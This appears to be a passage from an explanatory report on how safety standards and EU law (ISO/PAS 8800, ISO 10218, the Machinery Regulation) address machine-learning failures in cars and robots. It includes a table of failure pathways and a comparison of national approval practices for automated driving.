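No single standard covers all the failure pathways. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, connects ISO 26262 (malfunctions) and ISO 21448 (performance insufficiencies) to machine learning. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for a trained component, show that the training and test data suit its operational design domain, give a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring the component in use. The specification is voluntary and sets no general limit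 on how many pedestrians a detector may miss.

Part 1 of ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots, and Part 2 covers complete robot installations. The standard requires a risk assessment and reliable safety functions, such as protective stops and limits on speed and force. These functions are meant to contain a robot whatever its main software does, so they suit learned controllers well. The standard doesn't cover how to train or test a neural network, and it doesn't apply to service robots in public places, flying robots or underwater robots.

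The EU Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It is binding law and covers most robots sold in the EU, but not ordinary cars or aircraft. An independent body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Manufacturers must also make sure that such machines don't act beyond their defined task and space, and must enable software-based safety systems to record data on their safety-related decisions. The regulation uses the term "self-evolving behaviour", which leaves room for dispute over whether it covers a network that engineers train once and then freeze. A learned planner may also be exempt from the outside assessment if a separate, conventional device performs the safety function.

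| Pathway | Main requirements | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor degradation | ISO 26262 covers broken sensors, and ISO 21448 covers intact ones at their limits. ISO 10218 demands safety functions that respond to their own faults | At what visibility a machine must slow down or stop |
| Perception errors | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 require developers to look for insufficiencies and test for them | How many misses are acceptable |
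| Faults in the world model | ISO 21448 asks for a search for unknown hazardous situations, and robot makers must assess foreseeable uses | A category missing from the software may also be missing from the assessment |
| Reasoning errors | ISO 21448 includes planning, and the Machinery Regulation limits the machine to its task and space | How to weigh one risk against another |
| Software bugs | ISO 26262 prescribes development and test methods that get stricter with the danger. Machine standards do the same for safety functions | Bugs in software that nobody classed as safety-related |
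| Misapplied algorithms | ISO/PAS 8800 ties data to the intended domain. Under the Machinery Regulation, whoever substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties | Whether a new workplace or a higher speed counts as a substantial modification |

The last row would matter to the warehouse owner who connected a stock-counting detector to a robot arm. If that connection is a substantial modification, the owner becomes responsible for proving that the altered machine is safe.

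Countries also differ in when they check a car's safety. The United States lets manufacturers certify their own cars and relies on NHTSA to find defects afterwards, so the investigation of FSD began only after several crashes. According to Digital Trends, China's first mandatory standard for highly automated driving, which takes effect in July 2027, sets requirements for responding to hazards and calls for tests by outside organisations. Even when a regulator approves a system in advance, outsiders may not be able to find out how it performs in fog. The Dutch regulator approved the supervised version of FSD in April 2026 and, Popa reports, sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.
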